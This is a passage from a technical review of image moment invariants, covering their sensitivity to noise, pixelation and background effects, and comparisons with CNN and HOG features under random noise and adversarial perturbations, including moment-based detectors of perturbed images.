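A formula also lets us calculate the effect of some kinds of damage in advance. Hao and colleagues do this for the blur that results when a camera moves in a straight line at constant speed. The blurred image is an average of shifted copies, spread evenly on either side of the middle one. If the camera's movement spreads each point over a horizontal distance D, μ₂₀ rises by μ₀₀D²/12, but the four central moments of order 3 do not change. The invariants ψ₃, ψ₄, ψ₅ and ψ₇ use only these moments and the total brightness, so they need no training to withstand this kind of blur, as long as the smeared object stays inside the frame.

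The argument is convincing for geometric changes and for low-order moments. It is weaker for high-order moments such as μ₇₃, which have exact formulas but no everyday meaning. A proof of rotation invariance also does not guarantee stability to noise, which depends on the size of the weights.

### Noise in a single moment

A moment is a weighted sum of the pixels, so the effect of noise on it is easy to derive. Call the weights wᵢ, and suppose that each pixel fᵢ receives independent noise zᵢ with mean 0 and variance σ². The noisy moment is

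Σ wᵢ(fᵢ + zᵢ) = Σ wᵢfᵢ + Σ wᵢzᵢ

The second sum is the error. Variances of independent terms add, and multiplying a term by wᵢ multiplies its variance by wᵢ², so

variance of the moment = σ² Σ wᵢ²

In a 5 × 5 image with coordinates from −2 to 2 and a brightness of 1 everywhere, the weights for x² are 4, 1, 0, 1 and 4 along each row. They sum to 10 per row and 50 in total, and their squares sum to 170. The typical error is therefore √170 σ ≈ 13.0σ, or 0.26σ relative to the signal of 50.

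| Weight | Signal | Typical error | Error as a share of the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (order 0) | 25 | 5.0σ | 0.20σ |
| x² | 50 | 13.0σ | 0.26σ |
| x⁴ | 170 | 50.7σ | 0.30σ |

The share rises because high powers concentrate the weight on fewer pixels, and averaging over fewer pixels removes less noise. Equal weights average over all 25 pixels. With x⁴, the outermost columns have 16 times the weight of their neighbours, and the moment is as noisy as a plain average of about 11 pixels. For very high powers, only the 10 pixels in the two outer columns matter, and the share approaches 1/√10 ≈ 0.32σ.

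On a finer grid, the share keeps growing up to higher orders. Pawlak's formula for the noise variance implies that, for a uniformly bright image and an even power p, the share is (p + 1)/√(2p + 1) times its value for order 0. The factor is 1.3 for x², 2.4 for x¹⁰ and 3.3 for x²⁰.

Changing the coordinate units changes the absolute errors but not their shares of the signals. If the coordinates on the 5 × 5 grid run from −1 to 1 instead, every x² weight is a quarter as large and every x⁴ weight a sixteenth. The errors for the three moments are then 5.0σ, 3.3σ and 3.2σ, so they fall with order instead of rising. The signals shrink by the same factors, so the shares are still 0.20σ, 0.26σ and 0.30σ.

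A uniformly bright image is a favourable case. Third-order moments are zero for a symmetrical object and small for a nearly symmetrical one, so modest noise can swamp them. Five of Hu's seven invariants depend on these moments. Pawlak adds that Hu's formulas multiply moments together, which can magnify errors. ψ₅ and ψ₇ are sums of products of four third-order moments, so if all these moments are 5% too large, both invariants are about 22% too large.

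### Noise in high orders

Low-order moments are less noisy but miss detail. Abu-Mostafa and Psaltis constructed two visibly different images for which all 65 invariants up to order 10 are zero. The brightness of these images cycled more than ten times per turn around the circle, too rapidly for any of these moments to capture. Describing such images requires higher-order moments, so it matters how quickly noise grows with order.

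Teh and Chin (1988), in *On Image Analysis by the Methods of Moments*, compared six kinds of moment, including geometric, Legendre and Zernike moments. They assessed how well each represents an image, how sensitive it is to noise and how much its values repeat one another. In their analysis, noise variance rises with order, and the paper became a standard reference for the view that high-order moments are sensitive to noise.

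Two other analyses appear to contradict it. Abu-Mostafa and Psaltis found that for complex moments on the unit disc, which weight each pixel by (x + iy)ᵖ(x − iy)^q, the noise variance is proportional to 1/(p + q + 1), so it falls with order. Pawlak derived a bound that also falls with order for Legendre moments, which use the Legendre polynomials P_p(x)P_q(y) as weights on a square:

variance ≤ 4σ²Δ² / ((2p + 1)(2q + 1))

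where Δ is the width of a pixel. Pawlak attributes the difference from Teh and Chin's result to normalisation. Rebuilding an image from its Legendre moments requires multiplying each by (2p + 1)(2q + 1)/4. If the definition of the moment already includes this factor, the same bound becomes σ²Δ²(2p + 1)(2q + 1)/4, which rises with order.

The analyses therefore differ more in the units they use than in their findings about noise, and the error as a share of the signal is again a better guide. Abu-Mostafa and Psaltis list the complex moments of a common test photograph. The total brightness is 10.0, but the moment with p = 6 and q = 0 has a magnitude of only 0.067. By their variance formula, the typical error for this moment is 0.38 times that for total brightness, but about 56 times as large as a share of the signal. The moment with p = q = 3 has the same order but ignores angles. Its value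 is 2.4, and its error as a share of the signal is only 1.6 times that for total brightness. A moment's sensitivity to noise thus depends on both its order and how much of the pattern it measures is present in the image.

Pawlak tested the effect in practice by rebuilding a 24 × 24 image of a Chinese character from its Legendre moments. The character and its background differed by 10 grey levels, and the added noise had a standard deviation of 2. With moments up to order 3, the squared error of the reconstruction was 16.3. It fell to 6.1 at order 35, then rose to 8.4 at order 56 because the extra moments added more noise than detail. With stronger noise, the best order was lower.

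### Why orthogonal weights help

The weights of geometric moments overlap heavily. On the 5-pixel row, the weights for x² are (4, 1, 0, 1, 4) and those for x⁴ are (16, 1, 0, 1, 16). Their cosine similarity is 0.98, so the two moments measure nearly the same thing and their errors are almost perfectly correlated.

Orthogonal moments use weights with no such overlap. On the same row, (2, −1, −2, −1, 2) can replace x², and (1, −4, 6, −4, 1) can replace x⁴. The products of matching entries sum to 2 + 4 − 12 + 4 + 2 = 0, so independent pixel noise produces uncorrelated errors in the two moments.

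In exact arithmetic, a complete set of orthogonal moments up to some order can be computed from the geometric moments up to that order, and vice versa, so using orthogonal moments neither adds information nor removes noise from the image. But orthogonal moments are easier to use. If two geometric moments nearly duplicate each other, the useful difference between them is small, and noise or rounding can erase it. Pawlak describes rebuilding a noisy image from geometric moments as virtually impossible, whereas with orthogonal moments it only requires adding up the weighted patterns.

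Orthogonal weights also limit instability. If each weight vector has length 1, noise causes the same typical error σ in every moment, and the moments together have a Lipschitz constant of 1, so they cannot amplify the L2 length of a change to the image. However, the sum of the squared moments cannot exceed the sum of the squared pixel values. The moments of a detailed image must therefore shrink towards zero as the order rises, while the error stays at σ, so noise eventually overwhelms high-order orthogonal moments too.

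Zernike moments also represent the middle of the disc poorly when q is high, and orthogonality does not fix this. R_pq contains no power of ρ below q, so a moment with q = 10 gives almost no weight to that region. In their review *Development of image invariant moments*, Wang, Ping and Sheng (2016) show that a set of such moments gives effectively no weight to anything within a fifth of the radius. They prefer orthogonal Fourier-Mellin moments, which allow low powers of ρ for every q. With 64 moments of each kind, the Fourier-Mellin moments reconstructed a capital E in clearly better detail than the Zernike moments did.

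### A smooth window

Geometric moments give the most weight to pixels at the edge of the image, then drop abruptly to zero outside it. *Orthogonal Gaussian-Hermite moments for image characterization* (1997) proposed multiplying orthogonal polynomials by a Gaussian, a bell-shaped curve that fades smoothly towards the edge. In the version that Mo, Li and Zhao (2022), in *Gaussian-Hermite Moment Invariants of General Multi-Channel Functions*, use, the weight along one axis is, apart from a constant factor,

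H_p(x/s) · exp(−x²/2s²)

Here s sets the width of the window and H_p is a Hermite polynomial. The first three are H₀ = 1, H₁(x) = 2x and H₂(x) = 4x² − 2. With s = 1, the weight for order 2 peaks at about 2.3 near x = 1.6 and falls to 0.02 by x = 4, where x² is 16.

The Gaussian window reduces noise only if the object is near the middle. On the 5 × 5 grid with s = 1, the windowed order 0 moment of a uniformly bright image has a noise share of 0.29σ, worse than the 0.20σ for equal weights, because the window gives little weight to the outer bright pixels. But if only the central 3 × 3 block is bright, equal weights give a share of 0.56σ and the window gives 0.36σ, because the outer pixels it downweights contain only noise.

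Most moments defined on a square are hard to make invariant to rotation, but Gaussian-Hermite moments are an exception. Mo and colleagues cite a proof that any formula for a rotation invariant in geometric moments still works after substituting Gaussian-Hermite moments. For ψ₁, the polynomials add up to (4x² − 2) + (4y² − 2) = 4r² − 4, where r is the distance from the centre, and the two-dimensional Gaussian also depends only on r, so rotation leaves ψ₁ unchanged. Mo and colleagues value this property because it avoids fitting the image into a disc, which requires estimating new pixel values and loses precision.

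Changes in size are harder to handle. With a fixed s, enlarging the object moves more of it toward the edge of the window, where pixels have less weight, so the window has to grow with the object to keep the moments the same.

### How pixels break exact invariance

The proofs of scale and rotation invariance treat the image as continuous, but a digital image has only one value per pixel. Moving an object by a whole number of pixels or rotating a square grid by a multiple of 90° rearranges these values without changing them. Other rotations, and shifts by part of a pixel, create new values.

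Changes of size cause errors even for a perfect square. If a white square is k pixels wide, adding up its pixels gives

ν₂₀ = (1 − 1/k²)/12

instead of 1/12. At k = 4, ψ₁ is 0.156, whereas a true square has 0.167 and a true disc 0.159. The error from the coarse grid is thus larger than the difference between the two shapes. At k = 20, ψ₁ is 0.166 and the error has almost gone.

The error arises because the sum treats each pixel as a point at its centre. Pawlak instead averages the weight over the pixel's area. For pixels of width 1, this adds μ₀₀/12 to μ₂₀, which makes ν₂₀ exactly 1/12 for a square whose side is any whole number of pixels. The correction is exact only if the brightness is constant within each pixel. An edge that crosses a pixel still causes an error, though a finer grid reduces it.

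Zernike moments have an additional problem, because square pixels cannot fill a disc exactly. A common rule is to include every pixel whose centre lies inside the circle. On an 8 × 8 grid, this selects 52 pixels with a combined area of 3.25, about 3.5% more than the unit disc's area of π. On a 32 × 32 grid, the excess is 1.0%. Pawlak points out that estimating this error is the old number theory problem of counting the grid points inside a circle. Averaging the weights over each pixel does not remove this error.

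Discrete orthogonal moments, such as Chebyshev and Krawtchouk moments, avoid these approximations because their weights are exactly orthogonal on the pixel grid. According to Qi and colleagues, this makes them suitable for precise tasks such as compression, but their square grid makes rotation invariance hard to achieve. Pawlak objects that the weights have to be recalculated whenever the resolution changes.

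### Backgrounds and cropping

The proofs also assume that the object is on a black background and stays entirely inside the frame. Real photographs rarely meet these conditions, and the resulting errors can be much larger than those from the pixel grid.

Suppose a white 5 × 5 square sits in the middle of a black 25 × 25 image. Its μ₂₀ is 50 and its ψ₁ is 0.16. If we then add a uniform haze of 0.01 to the whole image, about 2.5 of the usual 255 brightness steps, ψ₁ rises to 0.77, nearly five times its original value. The haze adds only 6.25 to the total brightness of 25, but it adds 325 to μ₂₀ because most of it lies far from the centre. Wang and colleagues also say that high powers of distance give heavy weight to the background and suppress the centre of the image.

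The haze also breaks invariance to shifts. If the square moves five pixels to the right, the haze stays where it is, so the centroid moves only four pixels and ψ₁ rises again, from 0.77 to 0.90. Subtracting the centroid cancels a shift, as proved, only if everything in the picture moves together.

Cropping has a similar effect. If the edge of the frame cuts off one end pixel of the three-pixel bar, the centroid moves by half a pixel and ν₂₀ falls from 0.222 to 0.125. No formula can restore the missing pixel, and the moments correctly describe the two-pixel bar that remains.

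Separating the object from its background before computing the moments solves the problem of haze, but the proofs do not cover that step. If a program keeps only pixels brighter than 0.5, for example, a change from 0.499 to 0.501 adds a whole pixel to the object. At the object's edge, where the weights are largest, this can alter the moments far more than the same change in brightness would without the cutoff.

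## Learned and designed features compared under noise and under attack

In their 2021 survey, Qi and colleagues directly compared CNNs with orthogonal moments and found the moments much more robust to noise. Under the mildest noise tested, the accuracy of ResNet-50 fell from 99.33% to 3.03%, while the average accuracy of the moments fell only from 97.42% to 91.47%. However, the noise was random and clearly visible. The evidence on deliberately chosen perturbations is more limited, and it suggests that they can damage designed features too.

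### One hundred photographs under heavy noise

Qi and colleagues compared the features on 100 photographs, each 128 pixels square. They rotated each one to 36 angles, changed its size and position slightly, and added random noise at seven levels, from none to a variance of 0.3, which gave 25,200 test images. Each photograph was its own class, so the task was to identify which photograph a test image came from, and guessing would score 1%.

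The moment-based method matched each test image to the original photograph whose moments had the closest magnitudes. It needed only one copy of each photograph. ResNet-50 and GoogLeNet were pretrained on other images and then trained on all 36 rotated copies of each photograph, but on no noisy ones.

Some moments did much better than others. At a noise variance of 0.05, exponent-Fourier moments, which weight the distance from the centre with waves instead of polynomials, fell from 99.47% to 97.86%, while Zernike moments fell from 89.97% to 70.86%. Qi and colleagues attribute the weaker result to the Zernike weights, which cross zero less often and at unevenly spaced distances.

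Averaging explains much of the moments' success. A variance of 0.05 means a standard deviation of about 0.22, or 57 of the usual 255 brightness steps. Averaging over 128 × 128 pixels divides the standard deviation of independent noise by 128, so the image's average brightness typically moves by less than half a step. Averaging reduces noise in low-order moments in a similar way.

High-order moments benefit less, partly because the descriptor uses magnitudes. When a moment's true value is zero, noise gives it a positive magnitude, which makes the high-order parts of different images' descriptors more alike.

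### Training the networks on noise

Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Representing Noisy Image Without Denoising*, repeated the comparison with only rotation and noise. This time, they trained some networks on noisy copies as well as rotated ones, and for others they used a separate network to try to remove noise from the test images first. Without noise, every method in the table scored at least 99.9%.

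| Method | Training images per photograph | Variance 0.05 | Variance 0.15 | Variance 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, rotated copies | 36 | 3.44% | 1.03% | 1.25% |
| ResNet-50, rotated copies, cleaned test images | 36 | 51.81% | 11.47% | 4.00% |
| ResNet-50, rotated and noisy copies | 72 | 78.06% | 59.58% | 44.47% |
| GoogLeNet, rotated and noisy copies | 72 | 69.19% | 39.22% | 13.14% |
| Moments of the image, average | 1 | 100% | 87.88% | 33.31% |
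| Moments of the Radon transform, average | 1 | 100% | 94.13% | 44.19% |

Training on noise raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 3.44% to 78.06% at a noise variance of 0.05, so most of its original failure came from its training. At a variance of 0.3, the noise-trained network was more accurate than the average image moment, with 44.47% against 33.31%. The moments were more accurate at every lower noise level, although by only half a percentage point at 0.25.

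The strongest moments use the Radon transform, which replaces an image with its sums along straight lines at every angle. Along a line of 256 equally bright pixels, the signal adds up to 256 times one pixel's brightness, but noise that is independent across pixels typically grows only 16-fold. The transform would not weaken a chosen perturbation in the same way, because an attacker could brighten every pixel on the line, and those changes would add up as fast as the signal.

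Each average in the table also combines results from a smaller and a larger set of moments. At a variance of 0.3, the published scores for the larger set alone average 37.4% for moments of the image and 55.3% for Radon moments. The noise-trained ResNet-50 still beats the average for image moments but is clearly below the average for Radon moments.

### How far the noise contests reach

The two comparisons favour moments more than most practical tasks would. Each class came from a single photograph, so even the noise-trained networks had only 7,200 training images, all derived from 100 originals, whereas CIFAR-10 provides 50,000 separate training photographs. The programs also had to recognise pictures used in training, not new pictures of the same kind of object. ResNet-50 dates from 2015 and GoogLeNet from 2014, and neither comparison included an adversarially trained network.

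The noise was also much stronger than the perturbations in most robustness research. Its lowest nonzero level, 57 brightness steps, is about seven times the usual limit of 8. The contests therefore do not show whether the networks would fail under noise too faint to notice.

A more practical experiment in the 2023 paper tested whether a program could find a small patch within a 512 × 512 image from a microscope or a smartphone. Some of the images contained real camera noise. Qi and colleagues also rotated some patches and added noise with a standard deviation of about 26 steps. On the microscope images, Radon moments found 99% of clean, upright patches and 93% of noisy, rotated ones, compared with 68% and 65% for a method that used deep network features. On the smartphone images, the detection rate fell from 100% to 83% with the moments and from 71% to 70% with the deep features. The moments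 were more accurate throughout, but the deep features were more stable on the smartphone images.

Moments lose much of their advantage in small windows, where there are fewer pixels to average over. *A Principled Design of Image Representation* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) used windows with a radius of 8 to 32 pixels to match points between two copies of a photograph. Noise with a variance of 0.01 cut the repeatability of the matches from 94.26% to 35.60%, and a variance of 0.02 cut it to 21.98%. Two other hand-designed descriptors did slightly worse.

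The same two levels of noise did little harm in another task, where the program had to find letters in an image using windows with a radius of 30 to 120 pixels. The tasks differ in difficulty, but window size alone has a large effect. Averaging over a window with a radius of 8 pixels leaves eight times as much noise as averaging over one with a radius of 64, because the smaller window has 1/64 of the area.

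*Polar Separable Transform for Efficient Orthogonal Rotation-Invariant Image Representation* (Singh, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compares six kinds of moments on handwritten digits, without any neural networks. At the highest noise level, 0.1, accuracy fell from 98.33% to 97.06% with polar cosine moments, but from 97.8% to 78.9% with Zernike moments. The paper's proposed transform was about as robust as polar cosine moments and took about a thirtieth of the time to compute.

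The Zernike figure may be unreliable because the features appear to have been computed incorrectly. In a separate test, turning the digits by 90° cut the accuracy of rotation-invariant Zernike features from 87.59% to 80.21%. A 90° turn only rearranges the pixels of a square image, so correctly computed features would not have changed. The program may have placed the disc slightly off centre, and such an error could also affect the noise results. The 2021 survey also found Zernike moments the least stable under moderate noise, so the ranking is more credible than the size of the gap.

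Singh and colleagues also ran tests on CIFAR-10, where the classifier has to recognise objects in new photographs. The best-performing moments reached 46.15% accuracy without noise, about half that of the ordinary ResNet-18 described at the start.

### The worst case for one moment

Random noise is an easy test for a statistical moment such as average brightness, because most of the noise averages out. But an attacker who can change each pixel by at most 8 brightness levels can brighten every pixel by 8, which raises the average by 8.

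The following bound on the damage is an original calculation, not a published result. Suppose that a moment M = Σ wᵢfᵢ has no negative weights. Total brightness is one example, and the sum of squared distances from a fixed centre, weighted by brightness, is another. If no pixel moves by more than ε, M changes by at most ε Σ wᵢ. Dividing by M gives

|ΔM| / M ≤ ε Σ wᵢ / Σ wᵢfᵢ = ε / f̄

where f̄ is the weighted mean brightness, Σ wᵢfᵢ / Σ wᵢ. Brightening every pixel by ε reaches this limit, provided that none is too close to white.

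With ε = 8/255 and a weighted mean brightness of 0.5, the moment can change by at most 6.3%. This limit does not depend on the number of pixels, because adding pixels increases the moment as fast as it increases the sum of the small changes.

The bound extends to Hu's first invariant, ψ₁, which divides the spread of the brightness around its centroid by the square of the total brightness. If both weighted means are 0.5, the spread can rise by at most 6.3% and the total can fall by at most 6.3%. ψ₁ can therefore rise by at most 1.063/0.937² − 1, or about 21%. A perturbation that also moves the centroid cannot push ψ₁ past this limit, because the spread is smallest around the centroid.

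The bound is nearly useless when the background is dark. In the previous section's example of a white 5 × 5 square in a black 25 × 25 image, μ₂₀ is 50 and its weights add up to 32,500, so the weighted mean brightness is only 0.0015. Brightening the black pixels by 8/255 can multiply μ₂₀ by about 21. Moments are therefore most vulnerable to a chosen perturbation when a small object sits on a black background, which is the background that the proofs of shift and scale invariance assume.

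No bound of this kind holds if the weights have mixed signs, because the original moment can be close to zero while the possible change is not. For example, a row of five pixels might have brightness 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.52. With coordinates from −2 to 2, a budget of 8/255 has these effects:

| Weight | Values of the weight | Original moment | Largest change | Change relative to the moment |
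|---|---|---|---|---|
| x² | 4, 1, 0, 1, 4 | 5.08 | 0.31 | 6% |
| x³ | −8, −1, 0, 1, 8 | 0.16 | 0.56 | 353% |

An attacker can easily reverse the sign of the x³ moment, and so the direction of the asymmetry it measures. All moments with odd powers of centred coordinates, and orthogonal moments above order 0, have the same weakness because their weights also have mixed signs. High-order moments are especially vulnerable in smooth images, which contain little of the fine detail these moments measure.

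### From one moment to a whole descriptor

The effect of an attack on orthogonal moments can be compared with the effect of random noise. If the weights of each moment form a vector of length 1, noise of 57 steps on a 128 × 128 image typically changes each moment by 0.22. Under the same conditions, a chosen perturbation of 8 steps can change one moment by up to 4.0, or 18 times as much, if all of that moment's weights have the same size.

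The whole list of moments is better protected. With this scaling its Lipschitz constant is 1, and an 8/255 perturbation of the image has an L2 length of at most 4.0, so the list also moves by at most 4.0. If the lists of two originals are more than 8.0 apart, no such perturbation of one can make the program identify it as the other. Taking the magnitudes of the moments does not weaken this guarantee.

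A program that compared raw pixels would have the same guarantee if the images were not rotated. The 100 photographs may therefore be easy to defend simply because they look very different from one another. A classifier that separates cats from dogs lacks this advantage, because many cat and dog images have similar low-order moments.

### Histograms of oriented gradients

The most detailed recent test of designed features under chosen perturbations uses the histogram of oriented gradients (HOG), which describes an image by the directions of its edges. For each pixel, a program compares the brightness of the pixels on either side, horizontally and vertically. These two differences give the strength and direction of the local edge. The program then divides the image into cells, often 8 × 8 pixels, and adds up the edge strengths in each cell within a few ranges of direction, called bins.

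Finally, the program groups neighbouring cells into blocks and divides each block's numbers by the length of the vector they form. A 64 × 64 image has 64 cells of 8 × 8 pixels, so with six bins and one cell per block, the descriptor has 384 numbers. Blocks of 3 × 3 cells overlap, so the descriptor grows to 1,944 numbers.

Dividing by the length removes the effect of a change in contrast, since doubling every difference leaves the result the same. *Lateralized Learning for Multi-Class Visual Classification Tasks* (2023) describes HOG features as invariant to geometric transformations too, which is too strong because turning an image by 90° moves its edges into different bins and cells.

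HOG's normalisation can magnify faint perturbations, even though HOG sorts directions coarsely and adds up many pixels. Suppose a cell shows smooth sky, with differences of 1 brightness step between nearby pixels. An attacker who may change each pixel by 4 steps can change a difference by up to 8, so the perturbation can determine nearly all of the cell's histogram. If the cell forms a block by itself, normalisation then scales this histogram to the same length as that of a cell with strong edges.

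### Perturbations made for a CNN and tested on HOG

In *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms*, Hsain, Abdelkader and colleagues (2026) tested whether perturbations that mislead a CNN also mislead classifiers that use HOG. They enlarged CIFAR-10 photographs to 64 × 64 pixels and perturbed them with FGSM and ten-step PGD to mislead VGG16, a CNN. They then computed HOG features from the perturbed images and tested four standard classifiers and a small neural network on them, all trained on HOG features from clean images.

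At a budget of 4/255, FGSM caused relative drops in accuracy of 16.6% to 59.1% for the HOG classifiers, depending on the classifier and the HOG settings. A fall from 50% to 40% is a relative drop of 20%. AlexNet, which worked directly on the pixels, had a relative drop of 14.4%. At 8/255, the largest drop for a HOG classifier was 82.3%.

Enlarging the blocks from one cell to 3 × 3 cells raised accuracy under FGSM from 31.0% to 59.8% with a kernel support vector machine (SVM), which can draw curved boundaries between classes. Hsain and colleagues suggest that larger blocks smooth out the perturbation. Another likely reason is that a large block often contains a strong edge, which stops the division from magnifying faint differences in the smooth cells around it.

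The smallest relative drop in accuracy for HOG, 16.6%, is not clearly worse than AlexNet's. The HOG classifier fell 11.9 points, from 71.6% to 59.7%, while AlexNet fell 13 points, from 90% to 77%. The relative drop is larger for HOG only because its classifier started lower. With the same settings, however, a decision tree lost 51% of its accuracy, which the paper's summary of this comparison leaves out.

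A more serious problem is that Hsain and colleagues scored the classifiers on perturbed copies of their own training images. They also report accuracy on clean images held out during training, which makes it possible to see how much this matters. For blocks of one cell, the results under FGSM were:

| Classifier | Clean, held out | Clean, training images | Attacked training images, 4/255 | Attacked training images, 8/255 |
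|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three nearest neighbours | 26.9% | 54.3% | 30.4% | 13.9% |
| Decision tree | 23.4% | 35.2% | 20.8% | 14.9% |
| Linear SVM | 41.3% | 42.0% | 27.4% | 17.7% |
| Kernel SVM | 33.4% | 74.3% | 31.0% | 13.2% |

The nearest-neighbour classifier stores its training images, so a clean training image always has its own copy among its three closest matches. The attack at 4/255 cut the classifier's accuracy from 54.3% to 30.4%, but its accuracy on clean images outside the training set is only 26.9%. Much of the measured drop may therefore come from losing the stored match, an advantage the classifier would never have on new images. The same applies to the kernel SVM, which has the largest relative drops.

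The linear SVM gives better evidence because it did about equally well on training images and held-out ones. At 4/255, its relative drop ranged from about 24% to 41% across the HOG settings, well above AlexNet's 14.4%. At 8/255, all four classifiers scored far below their accuracy on held-out clean images. The perturbations therefore did lower the HOG classifiers' accuracy, although the headline range overstates some of the drops.

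Hsain and colleagues generated all the perturbations with one surrogate model, VGG16, and did not repeat their runs. Results may vary widely between runs. The small neural network was trained on the same clean features for the 4/255 and 8/255 tests, but its clean accuracy was 48.5% in one and 42.0% in the other.

The study also did not attack HOG directly. An attacker who knows the whole system could reuse the VGG16 perturbations, and could probably find more damaging ones. HOG's sorting step has an uninformative gradient in places, but Athalye and colleagues showed how to attack defences that include such steps. The measured drops are therefore closer to a minimum than a worst case. Hsain and colleagues cite earlier work that directly attacked HOG classifiers in a medical application and found them highly vulnerable.

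Hsain and colleagues report an average cosine similarity of 0.83 between original and perturbed images to show that the perturbations were faint, but this number does not fit their stated limit of 8/255 per pixel value. If an image's pixel values have a root mean square of 0.5, changes within that limit cannot lower the similarity below 0.998. Lowering it to 0.83 would require a typical change of at least 71/255. Even after the usual rescaling of pixel values for a CNN, the similarity should stay around 0.99 at 8/255.

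Two unrelated photographs can have a similarity of about 0.83 because all their pixel values are positive, so the program may have compared the wrong pairs. If the perturbations were that large, the results would not apply to the stated budgets. AlexNet's modest loss of accuracy makes an error in the similarity calculation more likely than such large perturbations.

In all 40 combinations of classifier and settings, FGSM did more damage than PGD. Hsain and colleagues suggest that PGD fits its perturbations to details of VGG16 that HOG does not preserve. But the pattern is not specific to HOG, because AlexNet also fell further under FGSM (to 77%) than under PGD (to about 83%). FGSM also changes nearly every pixel by the full budget, whereas PGD often changes some pixels by less.

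Like HOG, the scale-invariant feature transform (SIFT) is a designed descriptor with this weakness. It describes an image at selected points, such as corners. Qi and colleagues cite research in which imperceptible pixel changes removed such points or created new ones. An attacker can thus change which parts of the image SIFT describes.

Combining designed descriptors may improve robustness. Hsain and colleagues cite a system that used both HOG and SIFT to tell cats from dogs. Under strong FGSM perturbations, it scored 81.06%, compared with 70.38% for a VGG network. It also processed images at several levels of abstraction, so the higher score may not be due to the designed features alone.

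### Using moments to detect perturbations

Moments can also help protect a CNN without replacing its features. *Spatial-Frequency Discriminability for Revealing Adversarial Perturbations* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2023) uses Krawtchouk moments to detect perturbed images. Because moments are weighted sums, the moments of a perturbed image equal those of the original image plus those of the perturbation.

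In a natural photograph, most of the energy is in broad patterns, which low-order moments capture. A typical attack does not control how its energy spreads over coarse and fine patterns, so it tends to add an unnatural amount to some of the higher orders. The detector therefore relies on the moments' sensitivity, because a moment that stayed the same under every perturbation could not reveal one.

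The detector computes Krawtchouk moments centred on different parts of the image, adds up those with similar levels of detail, and passes the totals to an SVM trained on clean and perturbed examples. A secret key selects some moments at random, so an attacker cannot be sure which ones to leave undisturbed.

On ImageNet, with equal numbers of clean and perturbed images, the detector's accuracy ranged from 81.19% for PGD attacks on VGG-16 to 99.03% for FGSM attacks on a transformer, Swin-B. The published precision and recall imply that it wrongly flagged about 20% of clean images in the VGG-16 test. At that rate, if one image in 1,000 were perturbed in use, the detector would raise about 250 false alarms for every correct one. For the FGSM attacks on Swin-B, the false alarm rate was about 1.2%.

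A detector's accuracy also depends on the images used to train it. A detector trained on ImageNet was at least 99% accurate on three collections of face photographs. One trained on a collection of faces was only 58.82% accurate on ImageNet, not much better than guessing, because it flagged most of the clean photographs. On handwritten digits, detectors trained on one kind of attack were 88% to 100% accurate on others.

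Harmless noise can look like an attack, so Wang and colleagues added noisy and compressed images to their detector's training set and labelled them clean. The detector distinguished Gaussian noise from FGSM perturbations on ImageNet with 88.59% accuracy, compared with 90.95% for unaltered images. It is not suited to perturbations that do not resemble noise, such as a change in an object's colour.

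The attacks in these experiments targeted only the classifier. An attacker who knows about the detector could look for perturbations that mislead the classifier while keeping the moments close to those of natural images. The secret key should make this harder, but the accuracy figures do not measure how much protection it gives. *Hierarchical Invariance for Robust and Interpretable Vision Tasks at Larger Scales* (2024) also uses moments for detection, with moment invariants arranged in layers like those of a CNN.

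## Whether features can be stable and still tell images apart

A 32 × 32 grayscale image has 1,024 brightness values but only ten geometric moments up to order 3. Each moment is a weighted sum of the pixel values, so holding all ten fixed still leaves 1,014 independent directions in which the image can change. The moments are perfectly stable under such changes, so they cannot distinguish images that differ only in those directions. Adversarially trained networks have a milder form of this problem, since they usually classify clean images less accurately than ordinary networks do.

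### What low-order moments leave out

Adding 0.08, −0.32, 0.48, −0.32 and 0.08 to five neighbouring pixels in a row leaves all ten moments up to order 3 unchanged. Hu's seven invariants depend only on these moments, so they stay the same too. The first moments to change are of order 4. If the five pixels start at a mid-grey of 0.5, they become 0.58, 0.18, 0.98, 0.18 and 0.58, which anyone would see as stripes.

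This loss of information partly explains why low-order moments withstand random noise. Independent pixel noise spreads evenly over all 1,024 directions, so on average only 10/1,024 of its squared length, about 1%, affects the ten moments. An attacker who knows the formulas can put the whole perturbation into the directions that affect the moments.

Higher-order moments restore the missing detail. *Improving Shape Awareness and Interpretability in Deep Networks Using Geometric Moments* (Singh, Shukla and Turaga, 2022) cites Hu's theorem that the full infinite set of moments determines an image. For a 32 × 32 image, the 1,024 moments with powers from 0 to 31 of each coordinate are enough. But high-order moments are noisy, so adding them makes a descriptor more detailed but less stable. Singh and colleagues add that Hu's invariants have had limited use because they distinguish images poorly.

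How much the loss matters depends on the task. Every classifier has to discard most of an image's detail, and this does harm only when the classes differ in the discarded detail.

### Moments and network features on medical scans

Moments are better suited to medical scans than to everyday photographs, because scans vary less in framing and content. Di Ruberto, Loddo and Putzu (2023), in *On The Potential of Image Moments for Medical Diagnosis*, compared 20 kinds of orthogonal moment with features from AlexNet, VGG19, ResNet50 and GoogLeNet. They set the order of the moments to 5, which gave 21 to 121 numbers per image, while the networks gave 1,000 or 4,096. They trained five standard classifiers on each set of features. The table gives the best result for each type of feature and the score for always guessing the largest class.

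| Task | Images | Always guessing the largest class | Best with moments | Best with network features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of emphysema, lung CT | 168 | 35.1% | 75.0% | 79.2% |
| Type of brain tumour, MRI | 870 | 50.1% | 98.2% | 95.9% |
| Degree of dementia, brain MRI | 436 | 77.1% | 80.0% | 78.9% |
| COVID-19, other pneumonia or neither, lung CT | 4,942 | 65.8% | 99.1% | 99.4% |

The dementia scores are weak evidence about either type of feature. Of the 436 scans, 336 show healthy people, and many combinations of features and classifier scored exactly 77.1%, the same as labelling every scan healthy. The best moments classified only about 13 more scans correctly than this baseline. Choosing the best result also favours moments, because they had 100 combinations of feature and classifier and the networks had 20.

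The brain tumour result is more impressive, but the 870 scans come from a collection covering only 233 patients. Di Ruberto and colleagues do not report keeping each patient's scans together when dividing the data. If scans from the same patient were in both the training and test sets, the nearest-neighbour classifier that gave the 98.2% could score well by recognising the patient's head instead of the tumour.

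Di Ruberto and colleagues used networks trained on everyday photographs from ImageNet and did not train them further on scans, so the comparison probably understates what CNNs can do. Even so, a few dozen numbers from a fixed formula were enough for some of these tasks. On the varied photographs of CIFAR-10, however, the best moments in the earlier comparison reached only 46%.

Di Ruberto and colleagues call the moments robust because scores differed little from one kind of moment to another, but they did not test the features under added noise or chosen perturbations.

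### The accuracy cost of adversarial training

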